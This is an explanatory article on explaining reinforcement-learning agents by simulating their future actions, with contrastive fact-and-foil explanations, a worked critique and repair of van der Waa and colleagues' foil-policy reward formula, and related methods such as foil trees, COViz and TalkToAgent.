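# Explaining an agent's policy by simulating its future actions

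## What does it mean to explain a policy by simulating its future?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Training gives the agent a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In many modern agents the policy is a neural network, and a person who looks inside it sees only a great many numbers. One way to explain such an agent without interpreting those numbers is to run the policy forward in a model of the agent's surroundings and report what happens, such as the agent reaching the goal or running out of fuel halfway. The same model can be used to simulate what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

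### A small grid world

A toy problem from *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) is enough to illustrate the idea. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach a goal in the top right. Forest covers some of the tiles. One region also holds traps and a monster, which starts moving towards the agent as soon as the agent enters. Stepping into a trap, or onto a tile next to the monster, ends the run.

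Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. Here, a state consists of the agent's coordinates and whether forest, a trap or the monster lies on a neighbouring tile, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. In the grid, every step carries a small penalty, a step into forest a slightly larger one, and a trap or the monster a large one, while the goal gives a large reward. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent usually moves where it meant to but occasionally ends up elsewhere. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes distant rewards count for less. At 0.95, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%.

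Simulating an agent's future actions requires a transition model as well as a policy. The policy gives an action for the current state, and the transition model predicts the next state from that state and action. Because a policy contains nothing about the next state, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* that it cannot by itself answer questions about things that did not happen. For a toy grid, the designer can write the transition model. When nobody knows the environment's rules, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a separate model to learn them.

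The policy picks an action for the current state, and the transition model returns the next state. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is called a rollout. Because the transitions involve chance, two rollouts from the same tile can end differently. One can either follow the most likely transition at every step or run many rollouts and count how often each outcome occurs, where an outcome is any event the user cares about. If the monster catches the agent in 12 out of 100 rollouts, the estimated probability of that outcome is 12%. The accuracy of this estimate is limited by the accuracy of the transition model.

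### What a Q-value hides

Many agents already compute a kind of forecast, the Q-value. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted future reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method, picks the action with the highest Q-value. If someone asks why such an agent went up, "up had the highest Q-value" is an accurate answer but a nearly useless one.

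An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and −100 if the monster catches it, with a discount factor of 0.95, and ignore the small penalties. If the agent goes up, it avoids the dangerous region and always reaches the goal on the fifteenth step, so the Q-value of going up is 100 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 48.8. If it goes right, it cuts through the region. It then has an 88% chance of reaching the goal on the ninth step and a 12% chance of being caught on the fifth, so the Q-value of going right is 0.88 × 66.3 − 0.12 × 81.5, or about 48.6.

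The agent goes up because that action's Q-value is 48.8, higher than the alternative's 48.6. A user worried about the monster cannot tell from these numbers that one route is safe and the other ends in capture about one time in eight, and a user in a hurry cannot tell that the safe route takes six more steps. The size of the numbers is also arbitrary, because doubling every reward would double both Q-values without changing what the agent does. Madumal and colleagues call rewards "merely numbers" for much the same reason.

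It is possible to say precisely what got lost. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that the value of a policy from a state $s_0$ is a sum over all the states it may visit:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_{s}\lambda(s)\,\rho(s,\pi(s))$$

Here $\rho$ is the reward in a state and $\lambda$ is the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. For a policy that takes action *a* first and then carries on as usual, this sum is the Q-value of *a*. Each term pairs an event with how often to expect it. Summing the terms loses this information, and an explanation in terms of the future recovers it.

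Even the $\lambda$ figures can be misread, because discounting combines whether an event happens and when it happens into one number. In the example above, the discounted count for reaching the goal is 0.49 by the safe route and 0.58 by the risky one, although the safe route always reaches the goal and the risky one sometimes fails. Rollouts avoid this problem because they list events in order, with a step number for each.

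### Three questions about the future

If a user wants to know what will happen, running the policy is enough. The user might instead ask what will happen if the agent goes right, which could mean two things. The agent could go right once and then return to its usual policy, which is the case a Q-value covers, or it could keep going right until it hits a wall and then go up. Answering the second version requires a foil policy, one that behaves as the question proposes. Building this policy from a user's question is the main technical step in van der Waa and colleagues' method.

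Answering "Why up rather than right?" takes more than either of these. The philosophy behind the question comes from Miller (2017), whose *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reviews more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. Its best-known conclusion is that people who ask why P happened want to know why P happened rather than some Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q, which did not happen, the foil.

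Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. In the grid world, "because the goal gives a reward of 100" is likewise a bad explanation for going up rather than right, since it is equally true of both.

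The questioner needs to know how the two cases differ. In Lipton's account, explaining why P rather than Q means citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. This makes the job easier, because the explainer can leave out every cause the two cases share. For rollouts, this means simulating both the fact and the foil and reporting only the outcomes that differ. With the invented numbers, the explanation would be that going right would save six steps, but the monster would catch the agent in 12 runs out of 100. It can omit the patch of forest that both routes cross. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, complains that most systems built to answer why-not questions make no explicit use of the difference. Printing two full rollouts side by side would have the same fault, because the user would have to compare them.

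Users often don't state the foil. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg tested how listeners infer it, using 200 people and 15 short stories. In one story, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The question could be about why Sally did it rather than Frank, why she opened the window rather than leaving it shut, or why she used the window rather than the air conditioning. One group of participants chose among these readings. Other groups judged which alternative might happen next, which was closest to the actual event, and which could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead tracked the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation. Four language models given the same task were much less consistent. An explanation system must also guess the foil unless it asks the user. In some of their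 examples, van der Waa and colleagues used the agent's second-best action as the foil, which is convenient but may not be the alternative the user has in mind.

*Contrastive* explanations are easy to confuse with *counterfactual* ones, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. A counterfactual explanation, in this sense, identifies the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, the agent would have gone right if the monster had been two tiles further away. A contrastive explanation by rollout keeps the situation the same and compares the consequences of two courses of action.

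### Pointing at inputs instead

Most research on explaining single actions examines the inputs to the decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which covers more than 250 papers, counts 54 works that explain an action by the importance of input features and 31 that explain it by expected outcomes. Works in the first group most often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the choice.

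On the grid, such a map might highlight the monster's tile. The user then knows that the monster mattered, but not whether going up leads away from it or how likely a capture is. The map might also have highlighted that tile if the agent had gone right. Miller's 2021 paper describes the same problem in image classification, where highlighting the beak, feathers and feet doesn't explain why a program labelled a picture as a crow and not a magpie, because magpies have those too.

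However, examining inputs can reveal what rollouts miss. Suppose a smudge appeared in the corner of the screen during training whenever the monster was near, and the agent learned to turn upwards when it saw the smudge. Its rollouts could look sensible, with the agent turning upwards and avoiding the monster, but a saliency map would show that it was relying on the smudge. A future capture cannot cause the agent to turn now. It helps explain the turn only because training penalised captures and so presumably shaped the policy to avoid them. Miller's review distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision is good, from an account of how the decision came about. A rollout alone supports the justification. Identifying the agent's actual reasons requires a further argument about what the agent learned.

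Simulatability, meaning a person's ability to predict what a model will do, is a different idea in spite of the name.

### Early work

The first explanations of this kind were for policies that a computer had planned from a known model rather than learned by trial and error. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) explains a recommended action by identifying the variable most relevant to it. The method was meant to help power-plant operators, who have to absorb a lot of information in an emergency. Khan and colleagues thought one variable was not enough and looked more than one step ahead.

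Their main example was a course adviser for students at the University of Waterloo, with transition probabilities drawn from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The program filled in fixed sentences with the $\lambda$ figures. For instance, it would recommend a pair of courses because they were likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", and no other choice had a higher figure. To keep the explanation short, the program included only enough of these sentences to prove that the recommended action beat every alternative. One or two were enough in all 182 student situations they tried.

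A second program, which prompted people with dementia through washing their hands, justified staying silent partly because this would lead to a state with no prompt about 12.71 times. With a discount factor of 0.95, the count can never go above 20, so 12.71 is more frequent than it sounds over a horizon of 100 steps. Khan and colleagues accept that users may need to be told about the discounting.

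When they showed the course explanations to 37 students, students repeatedly asked why the explained action was better than the one they would have picked. They extended the program to fill in the same sentences for the student's preferred action, which is a contrast between fact and foil, though they did not call it that. They also used the same model to produce the policy and the explanation, so the two could not conflict, an advantage that most later work lacks.

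In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) let human co-workers question robot controllers, including ones trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their method uses classifiers to turn raw state features into readable statements, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest", and then searches for the combinations of statements that tend to go with each action. On the grid, it could answer "when do you go up?" with "when there is forest to my right and no wall above". Hayes and Shah present the method as a way to help non-experts diagnose faults.

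The method would give the same description whether going up led to the goal or into a trap. Van der Waa and colleagues' central objection was that it describes what the agent does without explaining it in terms of rewards or the states that follow. They also expected the lists of conditions to become unreadable in larger problems. They still used the readable statements and the classifiers, but applied them to the states that a transition model predicts.

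## How does the van der Waa method answer "why not do it my way?"

In van der Waa and colleagues' running example, a user watching the agent in the grid world asks why it moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then moving up. To compare the two courses of action, the method first turns the user's alternative from a sentence into a foil policy.

The paper sets out the method in five equations and a few sentence templates. One of the equations, the formula for the foil policy's rewards, does not produce the behaviour that the text describes. The paper's only evaluation is a survey of which example explanations 82 people preferred, which does not test whether the equations work as described.

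### Translating states into words

To make states and rewards readable, the designer adds two functions. The first, $k$, turns each state into a list of yes-or-no statements like those of Hayes and Shah, here called concepts. The second, $t$, takes a situation and an action and gives the probability of each outcome on a fixed list. In the grid, the possible outcomes are that the agent is at the goal, in a trap, next to the monster or in the forest. The designer also marks each outcome as good or bad, but these marks affect only the wording of the explanation.

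Both functions can consist of classifiers, which can be trained while the agent explores. The agent learns from the original states and rewards and never uses these classifiers, so a designer can add the vocabulary to any reinforcement-learning algorithm without changing what the agent learns.

An outcome missing from the list cannot appear in an explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest listing, for example, the outcomes the developer had in mind when designing the reward function. This is convenient, but it leaves out any side effect the developer overlooked. If nobody listed "blocks another robot's path", a simulated run could contain ten such blockages and the user would hear of none of them.

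The paper is also inconsistent about the input to $t$. Its definition gives $t$ the concepts, but the later equation for building an explanation gives it the full state. The full state is the safer reading, because "next to a trap" and "moves right" aren't enough to determine whether the agent is about to step into the trap or away from it without the agent's coordinates.

### Turning the question into a policy

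An agent trained by Q-learning ranks its actions by their Q-values, so one way to make it follow a suggestion is to raise the Q-values of the suggested actions. The method does this by adding a second table of values to the learned one:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the learned Q-values, $Q_I$ holds bonuses for what the user suggested, and $Q_f$ is their sum. The foil policy chooses actions from $Q_f$ the same way the agent normally chooses them from $Q_t$.

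For the example question, moving right needs a bonus large enough to raise its value above that of the learned action. Once the concept "wall to the right" becomes true, moving up needs one instead. The concepts therefore help define the question as well as phrase the answer, so a classifier that mistook a tree for a wall would make the foil policy move up too early. The paper presents a handwritten version of this scheme for its one example and does not describe a program that could derive it from a user's sentence.

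A program computes $Q_I$ by reinforcement learning. It runs the agent through the transition model and gives the agent a reward, $R_I$, whenever the agent takes the suggested action. According to the paper, rewarding only the suggested action greatly reduces the time needed to compute $Q_I$.

Van der Waa and colleagues prefer giving the agent bonuses for following the user's suggestion to forcing it to do so, though forcing it would be simpler. With bonuses, the foil policy still reflects how the agent selects actions, and it can depart from the suggestion when other actions bring more reward in the long run. A separate discount factor, $\lambda_f$, controls how far ahead the agent looks for bonuses. When $\lambda_f$ is near 0, only the next bonus counts, but when it is near 1, the agent may take other actions if they lead to more chances to do what the user suggested.

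Because of this flexibility, a user who asks about one route may see the consequences of another. In an extreme case, where every move to the right earns a bonus and $\lambda_f$ is close to 1, the agent could step right, step back left and step right again, collecting a bonus on every other move without ever reaching the wall. The paper does not discuss this case.

*TalkToAgent* (2025), a later system, takes the direct approach of using a language model to write the foil policy as program code. If a user asks how a simple on-off controller would compare with the learned policy, the system generates that controller and compares the results. For a vaguer request, such as more aggressive behaviour, it adjusts the agent's actions by a factor above 1 for aggressive behaviour or between 0 and 1 for conservative behaviour.

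Code is easier to check than a table of bonuses, because a programmer can read what it does at the wall. It also seems better suited to a question as specific as "right until the wall, then up". Bonuses suit looser suggestions, such as keeping to the right, where the user would probably want the agent to step around a trap.

$Q_f$ serves only to rank actions. Its values are not forecasts, because each one adds together values from two different futures. In $Q_t$, the agent returns to its learned policy after the next action, while in $Q_I$ it keeps collecting bonuses. The consequences described to the user come from simulating the foil policy.

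### How the suggestion wears off

Someone who asks about the next few moves is probably not proposing a new policy for the whole grid. The method therefore shrinks the bonus as the simulated agent moves away from where it was when the user asked:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the state the question was about, $s_t$, and a later simulated state, $s_i$, while $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $w$ falls. The weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, 0.018 at $2\sigma$ and 0.0001 at $3\sigma$. By then the bonus is negligible and the agent is back on its learned policy, so the paper recommends simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps when building $Q_I$.

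Limiting the foil in this way fits the philosophy of contrastive questions. Miller quotes Lipton's requirement that the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, against which the differences stand out. Two policies that start in the same state and disagree only briefly meet this requirement well.

The recommendation of $3\sigma$ steps assumes that each step takes the agent about one unit further away. The weight depends on distance, not time, so the bonus does not fade if the agent paces back and forth nearby. If a user asks a robot why it does not wait where it is, the distance stays at zero however long the simulation runs. The designer must also choose the distance function, which is easy for tiles on a grid but much harder for states that combine a position, a fuel level and a monster's location.

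### The reward formula as printed

In slightly more compact notation, the paper's formula for the foil policy's reward is

$$R_I=(1+\epsilon)\,\frac{\lambda_f}{\lambda}\,w\,\left[r_f-r_t\right]$$

Here $r_f$ is the agent's ordinary reward for taking the suggested action, $a_f$, in the simulated state, and $r_t$ is that for taking the learned action, $a_t$, there. The original discount factor is $\lambda$, and $\epsilon$ is a positive number that sets how strongly to favor the suggested action. According to the text, the bracket is the reward the suggested action needs to beat the learned one.

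Invented numbers show that it does not. In the earlier example, going up from the starting tile had a Q-value of 48.8 and going right had one of 48.6, so going right needs a bonus of more than 0.2. Let an ordinary step cost 0.1 and a step into forest 0.2, let $\epsilon$ be 0.1, and let the two discount factors be equal. Holding the Q-values fixed and counting only the bonus for the first move, the formula gives these results:

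| Terrain | Bonus for going right | $Q_f$ of right | $Q_f$ of up | Foil policy's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground both ways | 0 | 48.60 | 48.80 | Up |
| Forest to the right | −0.11 | 48.49 | 48.80 | Up |
| Forest above | +0.11 | 48.71 | 48.80 | Up |

The user suggested going right, but the foil policy goes up every time. On open ground, both moves earn the same reward, so the bonus is zero. With forest to the right, going right earns a lower immediate reward, and the bonus becomes a penalty. With forest above, the bonus is positive but too small to make the policy go right. If a trap worth −100 lay to the right, the bonus would be about −110, even though a user who asks why the agent doesn't step there particularly needs to see what would happen.

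The agent's preference for going up depends mostly on what happens later, but the bracket compares only the rewards of the next step. The subtraction is also in the wrong order, so a suggestion that the agent rates lower gets a smaller bonus when it needs a larger one. Assuming the two rewards are a misprint for Q-values does not help, because the learned action has the highest Q-value and the bracket could then never be positive.

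The ratio of discount factors has another problem. When $\lambda_f$ is 0, the ratio is 0 and so is every bonus. $Q_f$ then equals $Q_t$, so the foil policy is the same as the learned policy and the user sees the same simulation twice instead of a comparison. This contradicts the paper's claim that setting $\lambda_f$ to 0 forces the agent to perform the suggested action for as long as it stays near its starting state.

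These look like mistakes in writing the formula, and they don't undermine the idea behind it. The paper states the condition correctly in words: the suggested action's value in $Q_f$ must exceed the learned action's value in $Q_t$.

### A repaired formula

A formula that meets this condition has to use the gap in Q-values. The repair below and the calculations that follow from it are not in the paper:

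$$R_I=(1+\epsilon)\,w\,\left[Q_t(s_i,a_t)-Q_t(s_i,a_f)\right]$$

The bracket is now the amount by which the agent prefers its own action, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ makes the bonus slightly larger than that. The ratio of discount factors is gone, so $\lambda_f$ can be 0, which makes $Q_I$ equal to $R_I$. At the starting tile, the gap is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.22. The value of going right rises to 48.82, just above 48.8, so the foil policy goes right.

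The next tiles are harder. Suppose the wall is four tiles to the right of the start, $\sigma$ is three tiles, and the learned policy would go up from every tile along the way. The table gives invented Q-values for the bottom row, and the value of going right after adding the bonus, for a small and a large $\epsilon$.

| Tiles from start | $Q_t$ of up | $Q_t$ of right | Weight | $Q_f$ of right, $\epsilon=0.1$ | $Q_f$ of right, $\epsilon=2$ |
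|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 1.00 | 48.82 | 49.20 |
| 1 | 51.2 | 49.2 | 0.89 | 51.17 | 54.57 |
| 2 | 51.8 | 49.8 | 0.64 | 51.21 | 53.65 |
| 3 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 0.37 | 51.21 | 52.61 |

With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the agent goes right once. On the next tile, going right is worth 51.17 and going up is worth 51.2, so it turns upward three tiles short of the wall. With $\epsilon$ at 2, it reaches the wall, where the suggested action and the learned policy's action are both to go up.

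It is possible to work out in advance how far the agent will follow a suggestion. Call the gap in Q-values $G$. With $\lambda_f$ at 0, the suggested action wins when its bonus exceeds the gap:

$$w\,G\,(1+\epsilon)>G$$

$G$ cancels, so its size does not matter. Putting in the formula for the weight and solving for the distance gives

$$d<\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1+\epsilon)}$$

For $\epsilon=0.1$, this distance is only $0.31\sigma$. Doubling the bonus, with $\epsilon=1$, extends it to just $0.83\sigma$, and reaching $2\sigma$ would take an $\epsilon$ of about 54. The paper says that $\sigma$ controls how many states the foil covers and $\epsilon$ controls how strongly the agent prefers it, but in this case the two jointly determine how far the foil reaches. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a suggestion that must hold up to five tiles away needs a $\sigma$ above 16, so the rule of simulating $3\sigma$ steps requires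 at least 49 steps.

The paper also describes the foil policy as gradually returning to the learned one. But an agent that always takes the highest-valued action returns abruptly, because its choice switches at a single distance even though the weight falls smoothly. A larger $\lambda_f$ changes that distance because future bonuses add to an action's value, and the distance then has no equally simple formula.

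With any settings, a program can check the result by counting the steps at which the simulated agent followed the user's suggestion. If it did so at one step out of four, the explanation should include that.

### From two simulations to one answer

With both policies in hand, the method runs one rollout of each from the same state, taking the most probable transition every time, and translates each step with $k$ and $t$. For a policy $\pi$ and $n$ steps, this produces a set of pairs, each with the concepts $c$ and outcomes $o$ at one step:

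$$\mathrm{Path}(s_t,\pi)=\{(c_0,o_0),\dots,(c_n,o_n)\}$$

If the user asks only what will happen, a template turns the learned policy's path into sentences. The template has slots for the number of steps, the most common action, the concepts the agent will come across, the good outcomes and the bad ones. In the grid, it might produce: "For the next 15 actions I will mostly move up. I will pass a wall and a forest. I will reach the goal, but I will also walk through the forest." Naming only the most common action loses the order of the moves, so going up and then right sounds the same as going right and then up.

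For a contrastive question, the method subtracts one path from the other. The basic version is

$$\mathrm{Path}(s_t,\pi_t)\setminus \mathrm{Path}(s_t,\pi_f)$$

which keeps whatever happens under the learned policy $\pi_t$ and not under the foil policy $\pi_f$. Suppose that the learned route crosses a forest and reaches the goal, while the user's route crosses the same forest and ends next to the monster. The forest cancels and the goal remains, so the answer is that the agent's own route reaches the goal. The monster is missing from this answer, because it appears only on the user's route. Someone who asks "why not do it my way?" presumably wants to know what is wrong with their way, and for that the subtraction has to run in the other direction.

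The paper also offers the symmetric difference, which keeps every outcome that occurs on exactly one of the two routes. That would include both the goal and the monster, and it seems a better default, provided the explanation makes clear which route each outcome belongs to.

A set doesn't record how often something happens or when. If the learned route crosses one tile of forest and the user's route crosses six, both sets contain "in the forest" and don't show the difference. If one route reaches the goal on the ninth step and the other on the fifteenth, the sets don't show that either. The result also depends on whether the program compares whole pairs or single outcomes. A step through forest beside a wall and a step through forest away from one are different pairs, so a program that compares pairs would report the forest as a difference even though both routes cross it.

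Another template describes what the agent's actions prevent, but its slots contain outcomes that do happen on the learned policy's path. The outcomes the policy prevents are those found only on the foil path.

### The same idea for classifiers

Four researchers at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, developed the van der Waa method. Three of them also contributed to *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018), which applies the same kind of subtraction to classifiers. A classifier has no future actions to simulate, so the explanation compares input features instead of consequences.

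Suppose a program labels an iris as the species Setosa and the user expected Versicolor. The method gathers other data points, labels them with the program's own predictions, and gives more weight to those that resemble the flower. It then trains a small decision tree to separate Versicolor from everything else. The flower falls into one leaf of this tree, and the method finds the nearest leaf labeled Versicolor. It then removes the decisions that the paths to both leaves share. The few that remain on the path to the Versicolor leaf are the conditions the flower would have to meet to count as Versicolor.

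Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues tested this on three standard data sets (irises, diabetes and heart disease), with four kinds of classifier on each. The explanations averaged 1.33 conditions, for data sets with between 4 and 13 features. The trees' agreement with the classifiers averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect. For three of the four diabetes classifiers, the method sometimes found no difference to report. The reinforcement-learning paper gives no comparable figure, such as how often a foil policy did what the user suggested.

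The sample dialogue in the foil-tree paper appears to get its contrast backwards. The system tells the user that a Setosa would need a *narrower* petal, no wider than 0.8 centimetres, to count as Versicolor, but Setosa is the species with the narrow petals. The documentation for the released software, Robeer's *Contrastive Explanation (Foil Trees)* (2018), correctly explains a Setosa label by a petal width of at most 0.868 centimetres. The foil tree also subtracts in the opposite direction from the simulation method. It keeps the conditions that belong to the foil and not to the fact, and subtracting that way would have brought the monster into the answer above.

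The foil-tree package is no longer actively maintained, and its documentation points users to a new implementation in a toolkit called Explabox. Van der Waa's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for human-AI collaboration* (2022), develops and evaluates a core set of explanations for agents that work with people. Consequences have remained a theme at TNO. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025), Mark Neerincx, who co-wrote both 2018 papers, and two colleagues from Delft University of Technology recommend explaining potential consequences when an agent allocates moral decisions within a team, in situations such as firefighting.

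### One path out of many

Even with a working foil policy, the simulation can mislead because it follows the most probable transition at every step. It therefore leaves out events that are unlikely at any single step, however many steps there are. If each of ten steps carries a 5% risk of slipping into a trap, the simulated path never enters one, but the real agent has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of doing so.

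The comparison would also omit the danger from the monster in the earlier example. The monster caught the agent in 12% of the runs that began by going right, so on the most probable path the agent avoids it and reaches the goal six steps sooner. Comparing the two paths would therefore show no reason to go up, and the agent's choice would look like a mistake.

The function $t$ could partly make up for this, because it gives probabilities. For a step beside a trap, it might return a 5% chance of falling in, even though the path continues safely. However, the templates list outcomes without numbers, and the paper gives no rule for whether to list an outcome with a 5% chance. Listing only the most likely outcome would leave out the trap, while listing every possible outcome would warn the user about traps on nearly every route.

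Taking the most probable step each time does not always give the most probable path. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of drifting left, where three next tiles are equally likely, and a 40% chance of drifting right, where there is only one next tile. Choosing step by step leads left, onto a path with a probability of 0.6 × ⅓, or 0.2, even though the path to the right has a probability of 0.4.

How hard it is to find the true most probable path depends on the size of the problem. Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, show that the task is equivalent to finding a shortest path through a network. For a fixed number of steps, the running time grows in proportion to the number of steps times the number of possible transitions. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that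 the problem is W[1]-hard, which means roughly that any algorithm's running time is likely to rise steeply as the horizon grows. The two results are compatible because Han and colleagues assume a complete list of states and transitions, whereas the proof by Saulières and colleagues uses states that record every place visited so far, which are far too numerous to list. A program can find the exact path quickly on a small grid, but in a large environment it has to use an approximation such as the step-by-step path.

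But the most probable path can be a poor summary even when it is exact. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008) give an example in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, a paper about finding out why a system breaks a limit on the probability of some event. Their system goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. On the left, it has a 50% chance of moving on at each step. On the right, the chance is only 1%, so it usually waits a long time. Both branches eventually lead to the event.

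The six most likely paths to the event all go left, and the most likely of them has a probability of 0.2. The most likely path on the right has a probability of only 0.006, because the probability of going right is split among many possible waiting times. A user who saw only the top of this list would think that the system mostly goes left. The step-by-step method goes right but then waits forever, since waiting is 99% likely at every step, so it would miss an event that is certain to happen.

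Andrés and colleagues solve this by grouping paths that differ only in how long they loop, which leaves two groups with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Han and colleagues also warn that the most probable path is often far too improbable to account for an event. Listing more paths does not help much, because in one of their test cases the number required grew doubly exponentially with the size of the system. An explanation of an agent should therefore group rollouts by what happens in them and report how common each group is.

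Saulières and colleagues keep the step-by-step path but show it beside approximate best and worst cases. They find these cases by treating the environment as a second agent and training it to either help or harm the first. One of their tests used a frozen lake on which the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. On a 4×4 map, they compared the worst-case path from each of seven starting tiles with 10,000 random rollouts, and none of the rollouts was worse. On an 8×8 map, an average of 17% of rollouts were worse than the supposed worst case. On a map where a good policy can avoid every hole, the hostile environment learned nothing because it never pushed the agent into one. Saulières and colleagues count this as strong evidence that the policy was good.

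A worst case would have revealed the monster but not how often it catches the agent. A sensible choice of route depends on whether that happens one time in eight or one time in a million.

The method can, however, use more than a single path. Van der Waa and colleagues allow a learned transition model, and they also mention replacing the single path with a Markov chain, which gives the probability of every next state under a policy. That answers the objection in principle, but the way the method compares the two policies would have to change. Over many rollouts, almost every outcome will occur at least once under both policies, so subtracting one set of outcomes from the other leaves almost nothing. If the agent falls into a trap in 3% of runs on its own route and in 9% on the user's, the trap is in both sets and cancels out. The program would have to subtract probabilities instead and report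 the differences large enough to matter to the user.

The paper does not develop this version or go beyond the toy grid. It leaves complex benchmarks to future work and notes that simulating several policies at once in a large state space would take a lot of computation.

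## What other questions can be put to a simulated policy?

With a foil policy, the user proposes a whole way of behaving. Users can also ask about a smaller change, such as a single different move, or about something the agent does not control, such as the car in front. How the simulation has to work depends on what they change. The correct answer can also depend on whether the user asks "what will happen if you take the tunnel?" or "what would have happened had you taken the tunnel?"

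### One different action

The smallest change is to force a single action and then let the policy take over again. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this for a car on a simulated motorway. The car can speed up, slow down, move left or right, or carry on unchanged. At every step of a normal drive, the paper's program, COViz, saves the state, makes the car take its second-best action and lets the policy drive on from there. After seven steps, it returns to the saved state and continues the normal drive. The user sees the alternative as a red rectangle that starts around the real car and moves away from it.

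COViz shows the events that follow the forced action, which a Q-value reduces to a number. Forcing the action also avoids a problem with van der Waa and colleagues' bonuses, which can be too small to make the agent do what the user suggested.

The drawback is that the agent follows the suggestion for only one step. On the bottom row of the earlier grid, the learned policy would go up from every tile. If the agent were forced one step to the right, it would then go up, so the simulation would show almost nothing about what happens on the way to the wall.

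A good policy also tends to recover from a forced action. If COViz forces the car into the left lane, a policy that favors the right lane may steer it back within a few steps. The length of the simulation therefore matters, and Amitai and colleagues chose seven steps for this motorway. With too few steps, the difference doesn't have time to appear. With more steps, the result depends increasingly on later states.

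COViz produces an alternative for every step of every drive, far too many to watch. To pick out the most informative ones, it scores each state by comparing where the two futures end:

$$\mathrm{Im}(s_i)=\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

Here $V$ is the agent's estimate of future reward from a state, $k$ is the number of steps, and $p$ and $q$ mark the chosen action and the forced one. The score doesn't reflect anything that happens before step $k$. If the forced move takes the car within inches of a lorry at step three, but the car is back in its lane by step seven, the score will be close to zero and the user will probably never see the near miss.

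In *TalkToAgent*, users can hold a forced action for a chosen length of time. The system's test case is a set of four connected water tanks fed by two pumps, where a change lasting a single step might hardly show. The factor it uses to make behaviour more aggressive or more conservative is $\alpha$ in this formula for the pump voltages:

$$a^{\text{new}}_t=a^{\text{new}}_{t-1}+\alpha\,(a_t-a^{\text{new}}_{t-1})$$

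If the original voltages $a_t$ were 2, 4 and 4, then $\alpha=0.5$ gives 2, 3 and 3.5, a gentler rise, while $\alpha=1.5$ gives 2, 5 and 3.5. As written, the formula edits the actions of the original run, so the policy cannot react to the new water levels. The user sees the effect of this voltage schedule, which may differ from the effect of a more cautious controller.

Either the user or a search algorithm can supply the alternative run. Saulières counts six works that compare an agent's run with an alternative one, and three of them use a search algorithm to find the alternative.

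### A whole plan

Sometimes the user has a complete alternative plan in mind. The simulator can then carry it out action by action, without using the agent's policy. If the plan fails, the user will want to know which step failed and why.

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids a skull and collects a key. The agent plans to climb down, jump over the skull and take the key, at a total cost of 20. One user asks why the character doesn't walk left through the skull. Another asks why it doesn't attack the skull, a move the researchers added to the game for this example. In simulation, walking left fails at the skull. Attacking the skull lets the character reach the key, but the attack costs at least 500.

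Replaying the failed plan might not help much, since the user would see the character stop without learning why. The method therefore looks for a missing condition that the move requires. It uses an agreed vocabulary of yes-or-no concepts, such as "skull on the left" or "on a ladder", with a classifier to detect each one. The program lists every concept that was false when the move failed, then randomly explores nearby states and tries the same move there. If the move succeeds while a listed concept is false, the move doesn't require that concept, so the program crosses it off.

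Suppose "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder" were all false when the character failed to move left. The program finds a state where the character moves left without the key, and another where it moves left without being on a ladder. Only "no skull on the left" remains, so it becomes the explanation. If no condition remains, the vocabulary has no word for the real obstacle, and the program reports this. Van der Waa and colleagues' fixed list of outcomes has no comparable warning when it omits something important.

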